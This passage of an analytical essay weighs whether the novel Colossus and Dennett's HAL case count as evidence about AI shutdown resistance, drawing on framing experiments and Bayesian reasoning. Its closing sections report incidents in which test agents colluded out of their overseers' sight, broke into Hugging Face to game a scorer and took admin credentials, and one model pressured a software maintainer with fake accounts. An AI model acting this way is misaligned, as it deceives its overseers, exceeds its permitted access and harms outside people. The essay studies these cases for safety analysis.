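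Murder requires a guilty mind. The version of *Did HAL Commit Murder?* reprinted as Dennett (2020) compares HAL with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996. Deep Blue had purposes and something like beliefs, but they were all about chess, and it couldn't examine them. HAL notices when he is puzzled and mentions suspicions he can't put out of his mind. Dennett concludes that moral responsibility requires this ability to have beliefs and desires about one's own beliefs and desires.

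Dennett then varies the case by describing seven possible HALs, from a man hidden behind a fake control panel to a computer that has never had a body. He rules out the man because nobody could press the buttons fast enough. Programming a bodiless HAL by hand would take hundreds of "person-centuries", so he bets on Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT that was meant to learn as a child does. But the AI systems that now converse as fluently as HAL learned mostly from huge quantities of text, without growing up in a body and without anyone typing in what they know. Even someone as practised at this as Dennett can test only the versions he thinks of.

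Dennett also faulted Clarke for describing HAL as incapable of error while saying that it uses heuristics, which are shortcuts that save time by leaving some possibilities unexamined. Such a machine may rarely be wrong, but its shortcuts can always cause a mistake. Jones's experts trust Colossus in a similar way when they let it carry out its own safety check.

Dennett would defend HAL at trial by arguing that disconnecting him was an assault. Bowman removed HAL's memory units intact, so someone could have put them back, but HAL may not have known that. HAL may also have believed that the mission would fail without him. To decide whether this excuses HAL, Dennett asks what he would do himself if he thought his own mission mattered more than anything else. Imagining himself in HAL's place is a reasonable way to judge blame, because Dennett has already argued that only a machine with some understanding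 of human life could be to blame. The same method would be a poor way to predict what Colossus would do, since Colossus may have nothing like a human point of view.

### Six knobs on *Colossus*

Some changes to the story take away the machine's overriding aim or its means to resist. The conditional claim then no longer applies, but it isn't refuted. A change that keeps both but removes the machine's reason to resist is more serious, because it shows that the claim is missing a condition.

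The first detail to vary is whether the machine speaks. Colossus sends messages in English, which makes it easy to imagine a person at the other end. If it only received data and launched missiles, it would seem less like a tyrant, but disconnection would still defeat its aim, so the claim still holds. Silence would affect how it resists, because a silent machine could destroy a city, but the survivors might not know what it wanted them to do.

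The claim also holds for a slower takeover. If Colossus needed thirty years to gain control instead of a few days, it would have the same reason to avoid disconnection throughout. People would have much longer to disconnect it before it could resist, although they might come to depend on it so heavily that they no longer wanted to. The claim does depend on how fast the machine thinks. Dennett makes fun of the idea that a missile-defence program would be any use if it ran a thousand times too slowly to intercept a missile. A Colossus that slow could not resist disconnection, so the claim wouldn't apply to it.

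Jones's builders did too little testing, but more testing alone would not have changed what Colossus had reason to do. Suppose independent engineers had tested it for five years, including several attempts to disconnect it. If Colossus could foresee that resisting a test would lead the engineers to rebuild it, it would have a reason to cooperate until the tests were over. The claim still holds unless the engineers discover the problem and change the machine. If they gave it a further aim of staying correctable, and ranked that aim above keeping the peace, it would accept disconnection even while it controlled the missiles.

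Changing the number of machines causes more trouble for the claim. With only one machine and no Guardian, the reasoning is the same. But if a hundred machines had the same aim and could all do the same work, disconnecting one would hardly affect the aim, and fighting to save it might do more harm than good. That machine would have an overriding aim and the means to resist, but no good reason to resist, so the claim fails as it stands. It may still be true of the hundred machines as a group, since they would have a reason to stop people disconnecting all of them. If each had a different aim, each would again have a reason to protect itself.

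Copying has a similar effect. Dennett notes that once engineers had built one HAL, they could duplicate it by the thousand, like compact discs. If a copy of Colossus were already running somewhere else with missiles of its own, the machine in the mountain could let the technicians disconnect it and lose nothing. The claim fails for that machine, though the technicians would still face the copy's missiles. A Colossus that could copy itself but hadn't yet would have a strong reason to do so, and someone watching only the machine in the mountain might mistake its lack of resistance for obedience.

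The last knob is whether the machine has one aim or many. If it has many, the claim no longer applies, and the outcome depends on how much weight each aim has. Suppose staying connected is worth 10 points to the machine because it helps keep the peace, and defying its operators loses it 12 points because it also aims to obey them. The machine then lets them disconnect it. If defiance loses it only 8 points, it resists. Jones avoids this complication by giving Colossus only one aim that matters.

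### How much of the verdict *Colossus* has earned

The possibility claim easily survives this treatment. It is only about what *could* happen, so finding settings at which the machine behaves well does not refute it. Dennett's test about departures from reality is harder to pass. A machine that could converse, invent scientific theories and run a country's defences was a long way from any computer of 1966. Today's systems are much closer to it, and these advances in computing have made the story more useful to think about.

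The conditional claim must also specify that disconnection would defeat the machine's aim and that no stronger aim would lead the machine to accept disconnection. Both conditions are already in the five-premise argument. With them, the claim still holds under all six changes. It also passes Dennett's test of leading somewhere, because researchers can check its prediction that some AI systems will interfere if they learn that someone is about to shut them down before they finish a task. The details that make the book frightening, such as the speech and the sudden takeover, contribute very little to the argument, though psychologists can measure whether they sway readers anyway.

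Dennett's method provides no evidence for the likelihood claim. Even if each of the six knobs had only two positions, there would be 64 combinations, and Jones wrote about one of them. Engineers choose settings for reasons of cost, safety and competition, not at random, so we can't conclude from this count that the chance of a real Colossus is 1 in 64. Finding out which settings they have chosen would require looking at the machines.

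## What experiments show about stories and judgement

Dennett warned that the way someone tells a case can make people sure of a verdict the case doesn't justify. Researchers have tested this by giving different people different versions of the same case and comparing their answers. This has an advantage over varying the details in your own head, because participants usually don't know which detail the experimenter changed. Other experiments measure what readers believe after reading a story, and whether imagining an event makes people expect it.

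### The same case in a different order

Most early experiments tested people with no training in philosophy. Defenders of thought experiments could reply that philosophers would do better, which Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this defence in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, using moral cases that philosophers know well. The order of the cases affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's.

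In a larger 2015 study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read two stories about a runaway boxcar heading for five people. In the Switch story, someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other story, someone stops it either by pushing a hiker into its path (Push) or by pulling a lever that drops a person there (Drop). People rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

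The two acts got the same rating from 24 per cent of people who read Switch before Push and 45 per cent of those who read Push first. Most of the difference came from Switch, whose average rating was 3.2 when people read it first and 4.2 when they read it second. A rating of 4 meant neither good nor bad, so the same act went from slightly good to slightly bad. Philosophers shifted about as much as the other academics. Among 99 professors who specialised in ethics, the share giving equal ratings was 26 per cent in one order and 56 per cent in the other. That shift was bigger than the one among the other philosophers, but the group was small and the difference could be chance.

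The same people also chose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody, so it would also save 200 on average. Some of them read a version that described the outcomes as deaths, in which 600 people would die for certain under the first programme. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when the text mentioned lives saved, and 79 per cent when it mentioned deaths. For the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent.

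Some participants may have been answering sensibly. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "600 people will die" as "at least 600". On that reading, the safe programme really is better in the first version and worse in the second. But people who had just answered a question in one wording were less influenced by the other wording in the next question. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that this is hard to explain if people were only interpreting the words in the usual way.

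Reflection didn't help much either. The researchers told half the participants to think about other versions and descriptions of each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent a median of 98 seconds on the first boxcar story, compared with 49 for the others, but the order and wording affected them just as much. This suggests that Dennett's advice to vary the details may not help much, at least when people follow it for only a minute or two.

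A shift from 24 to 45 per cent could come from only 21 people in every 100, with the rest giving the same answer in either order, so the results don't mean that every philosopher's judgement is unstable. But philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about these cases shifted as much as those who didn't, so it isn't easy to know whether your own judgement is stable.

### Which results held up

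The boxcar stories illustrate the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In the first study, from 2012, 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading the cases in one order and 46 per cent after reading them in the other. The second study did not replicate this result. Its figures were 59 and 62 per cent, a difference well within chance. The order reliably changed verdicts on the cases, but it is less clear that it changed the principles people drew from them.

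Cova, Strickland and colleagues (2018) selected 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015 for *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*. Twenty teams in eight countries repeated them, and about 70 per cent of the studies gave the original result.

Whether a finding replicated depended largely on what the study changed. Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, reports that about 90 per cent of the studies that changed the words of a case replicated. Other studies kept the words the same and changed something in the surroundings, such as one in which a clean smell of disinfectant seemed to affect philosophers' moral judgements. Almost none of the studies of this kind that other teams have repeated gave the same result. Knobe admits that he would have predicted large effects in all the experiments he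 reviewed. He draws the same distinction between the two kinds of study in the title of a later post, *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real* (Knobe 2025).

Researchers still dispute whether verdicts vary between groups of people, such as those from different cultures. Knobe argued in an earlier paper that verdicts are stable, and Stich and Machery (2023), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, reply that his picture of the research is "radically misleading". But even if Knobe is right, stable verdicts may still be wrong. Knobe reanalysed a large international survey that asked whether people could have free will if everything they did followed inevitably from earlier events. About 47 per cent said yes and 53 per cent said no. If the question has a right answer, roughly half of the respondents got it wrong, even if they would all give the same answer again.

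Given these findings, readers of *Colossus* needn't worry much that the smell of the room or some other small thing around them affected their verdict. But wording and order do affect verdicts, and a novelist controls both for hundreds of pages. Jones puts the argument about deterrence in the opening chapter, so before readers see what the machine does, they understand why nobody can stop it. Someone who had just read "The Evitable Conflict", in which Asimov's Machines protect themselves without killing anyone, might judge Colossus differently.

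### Absorption and false facts

In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave students a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall. Students who said they were more absorbed in the story reported beliefs closer to those it suggested, for example that such attacks are common. They also criticized the story less, marking fewer passages that seemed false to them. De Smedt and De Cruz, by contrast, think that absorption can help readers learn.

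Currie, Ferguson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Fiction*, point out that Green and Brock asked for opinions immediately after the story, when some students may still have been upset. A student who agreed at that moment that the world is dangerous may have been expressing a gloomy mood rather than an opinion about crime rates. People who already feared such attacks may also have found the story more absorbing. The general finding that stories influence beliefs has stronger support. In 2016, Kurt Braddock and James Dillard combined the results of many experiments and found a small correlation, about 0.17, between encountering a story and holding the beliefs it suggested.

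It is less clear whether readers are more careful when they know that a story is fiction. Green and Brock found that it made very little difference whether students took the story for fact or fiction. But in an earlier experiment, which Borstner and Todorović find particularly alarming, two groups read the same story, and the group that believed it was fiction was more willing to accept its false statements, such as that mental illness is contagious. Readers may check a news report because they expect it to be accurate, and be less careful with a text that they think isn't meant to be.

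Simple facts are easier to study than opinions because the experimenters know the right answers. In 2003 Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger gave students short stories that made claims about the world, some of them false, and then a general knowledge test. Students gave more correct answers when a story had made the correct claim, and more wrong answers when it had made a false one. Many also thought they had known an answer before the experiment when a story had supplied it.

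Later experiments confirmed that readers pick up errors this way and found that this is hard to prevent. In 2006 Marsh and Lisa Fazio warned students that the stories might contain mistakes, but the warning didn't make them rely on the stories any less. Having them press a key whenever they noticed a mistake reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In 2013 Fazio and colleagues tested people's knowledge, then two weeks later gave them stories with errors, such as that Franklin invented the light bulb. Afterwards, some people gave the story's wrong answer to questions they had first answered correctly, even with the highest confidence.

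The feeling of having known something all along is a particular problem for Gendler's view that imagining a case can bring out tacit knowledge. Someone who finishes *Colossus* may feel that they always knew leaders were slow to act on warnings about a system they had praised in public. But Marsh's students had the same feeling about facts they had read a few minutes earlier. A better test is whether the reader can remember a relevant experience, such as a manager ignoring warnings about a new computer system. That memory would give the belief some support apart from Jones's novel.

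None of these experiments shows that the conclusions readers take from *Colossus* are false. The students learned true facts as well as false ones from stories. But a false story can make readers feel they have learned something much as a true one can, so the feeling has a likelihood ratio not far from 1 and is weak evidence that they have learned anything.

### Currie's doubts

Gregory Currie, a philosopher at the University of York, doubts that people learn as much from fiction as its admirers believe. He questions whether reading fiction is a reliable way to form beliefs. On this view, you know something only if you came to believe it in a way that usually leads to the truth. Someone who believes a horoscope that happens to be true has only been lucky.

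Whether readers can trust what they learn from a novel depends on the subject. Currie and colleagues discuss Hilary Mantel's novels about Thomas Cromwell, a minister of Henry VIII. *Bring Up the Bodies* is a fairly good source for the fact that Anne Boleyn was tried and executed for treason, because historical novelists normally keep to the well-known events. It is not a good source for whether Boleyn was as malicious as Mantel makes her, because the records leave her character uncertain and Mantel felt free to speculate. Readers who know how historical novels work therefore have a reason to trust the book about the trial and execution, but not about Boleyn's character.

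*Colossus* belongs to a genre with no such rule about machines. Readers expect science fiction to include computers that don't exist, so a writer can give a computer impossible abilities without misleading them.

A closer comparison is the 1964 film *Fail Safe*, in which American bombers attack the Soviet Union by accident despite precautions meant to prevent it. If the film had represented those precautions fairly, Currie and colleagues say, viewers would have had some reason to think nuclear war more likely than they had supposed. But the film depends on a mistaken account of them. Showing how a real plan could fail is still one of the best ways for fiction to provide evidence, because someone who knows the plan can check whether it would really fail like that.

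A writer could do the same for AI by setting a story in a company with real shutdown procedures and showing how a system might get around them. If engineers then agreed that the method would work, the writer would have found a weakness in the procedures. Jones had no such procedures to examine. The closest he came was the plan to disable the warheads during routine maintenance, and whether Colossus could detect that depends on abilities he gave it.

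The insights in psychological novels are harder to check than those in *Fail Safe*. In Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*, a father and daughter slowly reach an understanding, and many critics admire the book for its insight. But Currie and colleagues ask how anyone would find out whether real people behave that way. They suspect that a difficult style may leave readers with less attention for judging whether the characters are plausible, though they note that some research has found no such effect. Views can also seem more convincing when likeable characters hold them. Forbin, unlike Colossus, is sympathetic, which may make his warnings seem better supported than they are.

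Currie and colleagues therefore want something like an exam for readers. They see no reason to judge novels by asking readers whether they learned a lot, since we wouldn't judge a French course that way. Readers also tend to underestimate how much fiction influences them, and to think it influences other people more. Some experiments have found that reading literary fiction makes people better at recognising what others think and feel, but other researchers have had trouble repeating those results. At present, it is easier to show that people pick up false information from stories than that stories make them wiser about human beings.

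Currie and colleagues recognise that this comparison is a little unfair to fiction. Most studies use a short passage and test people immediately afterwards, while admirers of literature usually have the effects of years of reading in mind. An experiment that followed readers for decades would be very expensive. It would also have to account for the possibility that people who are already interested in others may read more novels.

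### Friend's defence

Stacie Friend, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh and one of Currie's co-authors, is more optimistic. In *Fiction, Belief and Understanding*, her 2023 paper for the European Society for Aesthetics, she argues that learning ordinary facts is essential to several of the deeper things people value in fiction. She had earlier written, in a paper that Borstner and Todorović quote, that fiction provides "hostile conditions for acquiring empirical knowledge" because readers may stop checking what they read.

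Her argument begins with how readers understand a story. An author can't describe everything, so readers fill in the rest from what they know. They assume that whatever is true in the real world is also true in the story, unless something about the story rules it out. Friend calls this the Reality Assumption. Readers of a vampire novel accept that there are vampires, but they still assume that the vampires drink ordinary human blood. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, an alien called Ford Prefect wants six beers just before the earth is destroyed. Readers understand him easily because they assume he has a human psychology.

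Readers can understand every word of a text and still be lost if they lack the relevant knowledge. Friend quotes a report of a cricket match that will baffle anyone who doesn't know the game. Understanding a story therefore involves constantly using beliefs about the real world, and it would be strange if readers never gained such beliefs from stories. If a novelist mentions a street in Edinburgh and nothing suggests that it is invented, a reader may reasonably conclude that the street exists. Friend also rejects the idea that fiction and non-fiction differ in whether they invite belief, so she thinks nothing in the nature of fiction prevents readers from learning facts from it in the ordinary way.

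This is a convincing argument that readers can learn some things from novels, and the experiments partly support it, because students did pick up true facts. But a reader has to know where the story departs from reality. Readers of *Colossus* can easily see that the United States of North America is invented and the Rocky Mountains are real, but it is much harder for them to tell which of the machine's abilities real computers have. Similarly, readers of *The Forever War* who know no physics can't tell its real science from what Haldeman made up.

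The Reality Assumption may also explain why readers attribute human motives to Colossus. Doing so may help them follow the plot, as it does with Ford Prefect, but it doesn't help them understand a real machine.

### Imagining an event and expecting it

A reader might learn no false facts from *Colossus* and still come to expect something like it to happen. Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, reported with the first in 1978, imagining a college football team's season had a similar effect. Imagining the result gave people no new information about the voters or the players.

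The usual explanation is that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily it comes to mind. If so, an event that is hard to imagine should seem less likely, and in 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues found that it did. They asked students to imagine having an invented disease. When the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, students who imagined them thought they were more likely to catch the disease. When the symptoms were vague and unfamiliar, such as an inflamed liver, students who imagined them thought they were less likely to catch it.

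A novel could therefore lead readers to overestimate some dangers and underestimate others. A machine that fires a missile and announces its demands is easier to picture than a system that people come to depend on over thirty years until they no longer want to disconnect it. Readers of *Colossus* may overestimate the first danger and neglect the second, although the book does not show which is more likely.

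Detail can have a similar effect. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together.

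These estimates can't both be right. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. Every case in which an invasion leads to a suspension of relations is also a case in which relations are suspended. The longer description seemed more probable because it gave a reason for the suspension.

In a better-known version, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, but 85 per cent chose it. Many later experiments have found the same error, though it becomes less common when people have to say how many women out of 100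 would fit each description. Some critics think people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. This reading can't explain the forecasters' estimates, because each forecaster saw only one of the two descriptions.

A novel contains far more detail than either example. A general claim might be that an AI system will one day seize control of a country's weapons. A more detailed claim, based on the plot of *Colossus*, is that two rival defence systems will ask for a link, exchange scientific theories, and seize control of the weapons after their governments cut the link. The detailed claim may well seem more likely to someone who has just read the novel, because each event leads to the next. But every added event makes the whole sequence less probable, unless that event was certain to happen given the others.

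A reader can still reasonably raise an estimate after reading a detailed story. A forecaster who had never thought about Poland might realise that an invasion was a plausible way for relations to break down. They would be mistaken to raise their estimate for that route without also raising their overall estimate for a breakdown. Similarly, a reader who decides that an alliance between rival machines is a serious possibility should put the chance of any AI takeover at least as high as the chance of a takeover by such an alliance.

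### Stories about AI

In a 2018 paper, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter used a survey of Americans to study the connection between science fiction and attitudes to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to these weapons.

This result dates from before most people had talked with an AI system, and it has two limits as evidence about stories and belief. People choose which films to watch, so those who watched more of these films may already have differed from other people. People may also oppose autonomous weapons without expecting them to rebel, for example because they think the weapons would obey their commanders perfectly.

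A better test of *Colossus* would randomly assign people to read it, "The Evitable Conflict" or a novel with no machines in it. Researchers would ask about the possibility, conditional and likelihood claims separately, before the reading and again some months later, when any fright had worn off. They would also ask readers to explain their answers. A reader who became more confident in the conditional claim might say that a disconnected machine can't pursue its aim, which is a good reason. But if a reader became more confident in the likelihood claim and could only describe what Colossus did to Los Angeles, the novel would have persuaded them without showing how likely such a machine is.

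## How far a novel should move a probability estimate

Suppose a reader who gave the likelihood claim a probability of 10 per cent finishes *Colossus* more worried about real AI, and wonders how much of the extra worry to keep. The novel could justify a different probability in two ways. Its existence might be evidence, as a footprint is, or the reader might, by following its plot, work through reasoning they had never worked out for themselves.

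### The novel as an event

The simplest observation to put into Bayes's rule is that somebody has published a novel in which a defence computer seizes power. If real AI systems are dangerous in this way, it was very likely that some writer would produce such a book, with a probability of, say, 0.99. If they aren't, the probability was still high, say 0.97, because thriller writers need villains and a computer makes a good one. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.97, or about 1.02. This raises the reader's odds from 0.111 to 0.113, and the probability from 10 per cent to about 10.2 per cent.

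Both figures are guesses, but there is a good reason to put them close together. In 1920, Karel Čapek published *R.U.R.*, a play in which artificial workers rise up and kill nearly everyone. No one would build a general-purpose electronic computer for decades, so he can't have been responding to signs of how AI systems behave, and writers evidently don't need such signs to invent a revolt.

A complete absence of such novels would have been more informative. On the same figures, its probability was 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.03 if it is false, a ratio of one third, so the reader's estimate would have fallen from 10 per cent to 3.6 per cent. But that outcome was very unlikely. The small rise and the large fall, weighted by their probabilities, must cancel out, because nobody can reasonably expect in advance that new evidence will make them more confident.

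Storytelling also affects which disasters writers choose. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), called the resulting distortion good-story bias. His example is a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning. That may be much more probable than heroes driving off an army of robots, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch". Jones needed a conflict between Forbin and Colossus, so the computer could not quietly guard the peace for forty years or kill everyone in the first chapter. The novel therefore had to fall somewhere between harmlessness and instant extinction, regardless of which outcome is most likely. This bias can make readers underestimate a danger as well as overestimate it.

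The best-known warning against using stories as evidence is *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He complains that when he says "suppose we build a very smart AI", people reply that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. They treat the film as a historical case, as if the war had happened on another planet, rather than as a prophecy. He once caught himself doing the same. When someone cited a weak character from a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he protested that the character had lost most of his equipment, and only then remembered that the character wasn't real.

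Yudkowsky also points out that a story contains no probabilities. He parodies a thriller whose hero has a 30 per cent chance of carrying a titanium sword and a 20 per cent chance of carrying a crowbar. A novelist has to choose one. Jones couldn't write that Colossus resists in 60 per cent of cases and lets the technicians disconnect it in the rest, so readers can't tell which events he thought almost inevitable and which he picked because they were exciting.

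Yudkowsky allows that an author's choice can be weak evidence of what the author expects. If Jones had been a computer scientist who cared only about accuracy, he might have written about a revolt with probability 0.6 if the danger was real and 0.4 if it wasn't. That likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise a reader's estimate that the danger is real from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent. But the weight of this evidence would come from his expertise and his honesty as a forecaster, and readers are unlikely to find either in a thriller. An essay in which he said what he expected would be better evidence.

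### Why a hundred novels are not a hundred witnesses

One novel may prove little, but there are many novels and films about rogue AI. If each were an independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.02, a hundred of them would have a combined ratio of about 7.2, which would raise the reader's probability from 10 per cent to about 45 per cent.

This is a mistake, because later writers had read the earlier ones. For two novels and a claim H,

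P(both novels given H) = P(first given H) × P(second given H and the first)

Once the first novel succeeds, publishers want more like it. The second is then likely whether or not H is true, so its likelihood ratio is very close to 1. Treating it as further evidence for H would be like Ludwig Wittgenstein's example, made in a different context, of someone buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

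Even writers who have never read one another aren't independent witnesses, because they all need a conflict that lasts for three hundred pages, and in the 1960s they all read about the same missiles and room-sized computers. Several accounts are stronger evidence than one only if each witness would probably have told a different story had the facts been different. A hundred engineers who had each tried to switch off a different machine would meet that condition much better than a hundred novelists.

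### Learning what your own beliefs imply

The calculation so far leaves out what is in the book. A reader may learn nothing about the world from *Colossus* and still discover that a machine with one overriding aim has a reason to stay connected. Standard probability theory cannot represent this discovery because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. A perfect reasoner would therefore learn nothing from the novel's argument.

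The statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Arithmetic determines the digit, but someone who hasn't calculated it can sensibly give each possibility a probability of one in ten. In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that the theory of personal probability should allow for this. He proposed counting something as possible for a person as long as they don't know it to be false, even if a better logician could refute it. Working out a consequence can then change a person's probabilities much as an observation does.

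Daniel Garber developed the idea in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), to solve a puzzle about Einstein. Astronomers had known since the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity gives the right figure, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. But if E is something people already know, its probability is 1, and Bayes's rule gives

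P(theory given E) = P(theory) × P(E given theory) / P(E) = P(theory)

so E seems to support nothing. Garber's answer is that physicists had learned something else, namely that the theory *implied* E. He let people assign a probability to the statement "T implies E" as they would to a statement about the weather. The main restriction is that anyone certain of T, and certain that T implies E, must also be certain of E. Garber showed that discovering an implication can then raise someone's confidence in a theory, though nothing in his account says that it always will.

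The same thing can happen to a reader of *Colossus*. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that a planned system will meet all five premises of the argument about disconnection. They have never thought about what would follow, and would give even odds that such a machine resists. This possibility contributes 7.5 percentage points to their estimate that the system will resist. The novel then gets them to work through the argument, and they see that a machine meeting all five premises would resist, so the contribution rises to 15 points. They were right to double it, although Jones told them nothing about any real system.

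A novel can legitimately change an estimate of how likely resistance is, but only for some readers. Someone who already knew Omohundro's argument about the chess robot has nothing to correct. Others should lower their estimate. For example, a reader who assumed that any powerful machine would fight to stay on may notice that the argument fails if the machine also aims to stay correctable. Readers can also be wrong about what an argument implies, as Lucretius was, so it is worth writing down the steps before changing the estimate.

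### A possibility that was not on the list

*Colossus* may also suggest a possibility the reader had never considered, such as two rival defence computers joining forces. In *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that when people become aware of a new possibility, they should take probability from the old ones in proportion to what each had, so that the odds between the old ones stay the same.

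Suppose a reader in 1966 thought there was a 60 per cent chance that a defence computer would work as planned, a 30 per cent chance that it would break down and a 10 per cent chance that enemy agents would sabotage it. After reading the novel, the reader puts the chance of an alliance between the machines at 5 per cent. The other chances fall to 57, 28.5 and 9.5 per cent, so a breakdown is still half as likely as success.

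The rule doesn't determine the 5 per cent. Bayes's rule can't produce it either, because it multiplies a hypothesis's existing odds by a likelihood ratio, and odds of zero stay at zero. Adding a hypothesis is therefore a different step from confirming one. If readers confuse the two, the error grows with every book. A science fiction fan who gave 5 per cent to each of twenty new plots in turn would have only 36 per cent left for everything they had thought possible before reading them.

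One remedy is to reserve some probability from the start for things nobody has thought of yet, and to give each new idea its share from that reserve. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson also object to Karni and Vierø's rule, arguing in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that a new possibility can properly change the odds between old ones. For example, a reader who realises that the machines might cooperate may also decide that they are more capable than previously assumed, and so less likely to break down.

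Yudkowsky thinks that finding the right hypothesis is usually harder than checking it, and he measures the difficulty in bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds. A scenario as specific as the plot of *The Matrix* might start at odds of one to 2¹⁰⁰. After 98 bits of evidence the odds are one to four, and seven more bits would make them 32 to one. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the scenario worth asking about, and people who begin by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* have skipped that step. Yudkowsky's worst fear is that other people's stories stop readers from imagining anything for themselves. That can happen, but Jones's allied machines show that a story can also widen what readers imagine.

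### The Hugging Face incident

Jones had no machines to observe, but sixty years later there is a good deal to observe. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the records, and their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems.

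The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in which many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Most were trying to learn how an automated scorer would judge them, not to find the answers. They wanted to fool the scorer into passing them on tasks they could not do honestly. But they expected a check that OpenAI had never put in place, and they could have passed with a trick they had found within hours.

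This evidence bears on some of the novel's premises more than others. It is mixed on the first premise, a single overriding aim. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their instructions but carried on anyway. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it". But two others showed scruples that Colossus lacks. One refused to take part, and the other vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it would have been manipulative.

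The agents were very unlike Colossus on the third premise, that disconnection would defeat the machine's aim. The agent that started the main message board handed its notes to a successor that had more time left. Others ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the rest. One would expect roughly this of a hundred machines that share an aim, since losing one hardly matters, although many of these agents also thought they had already spoiled their own chances of passing.

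The records include almost no test of the second premise, that the machine foresees disconnection and acts on it. Many agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs unexpectedly. Nobody knows what they would have done if they had been warned.

The fourth premise is that the machine has no further aim of staying correctable. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did. That is a bad sign, though an agent can fail to report a problem without resisting correction. When Hugging Face shut the agents out, some noted that they had lost access and decided to wait. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. In a typical example of the worst cases, an agent submitted malicious code with a misleading description.

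According to Scientific American, OpenAI deleted the message board and the agents re-created it by another method. That does sound like the scene in which Colossus demands its link back, but the agents seem to have rediscovered the idea rather than defied an order. According to METR's timeline, OpenAI wiped the earlier messages on 6 July and started new agents the next day. The agent that set up the main board on 8 July didn't even know about another board that had appeared about five hours earlier.

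*Colossus* may be too reassuring about the fifth premise, the means to resist. In Jones's novel, the government deliberately gives its machine control of the missiles. These agents got into Hugging Face without anyone giving them access, and by 13 July they had also obtained administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's internal systems. A company could therefore be wrong about what its own system can do.

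The incident also resembles the novel's most surprising idea, since machines that were supposed to be separate found each other and worked together. But about 95 per cent of these agents were copies of one model, while the novel's machines were rivals built by hostile governments. A fair assessment of Jones's foresight would have to count his failed predictions as well as this partly correct one.

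The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of them. Agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out, which weakens its evidence.

### The British test and the shutdown experiments

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, and in 9 of 43 runs it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, as AISI (2026) reports, the model submitted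 malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, but no real-world harm followed.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, but gave bad reasons for this. It also attacked in many situations where it said an attack would harm real people when the researchers asked it directly. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

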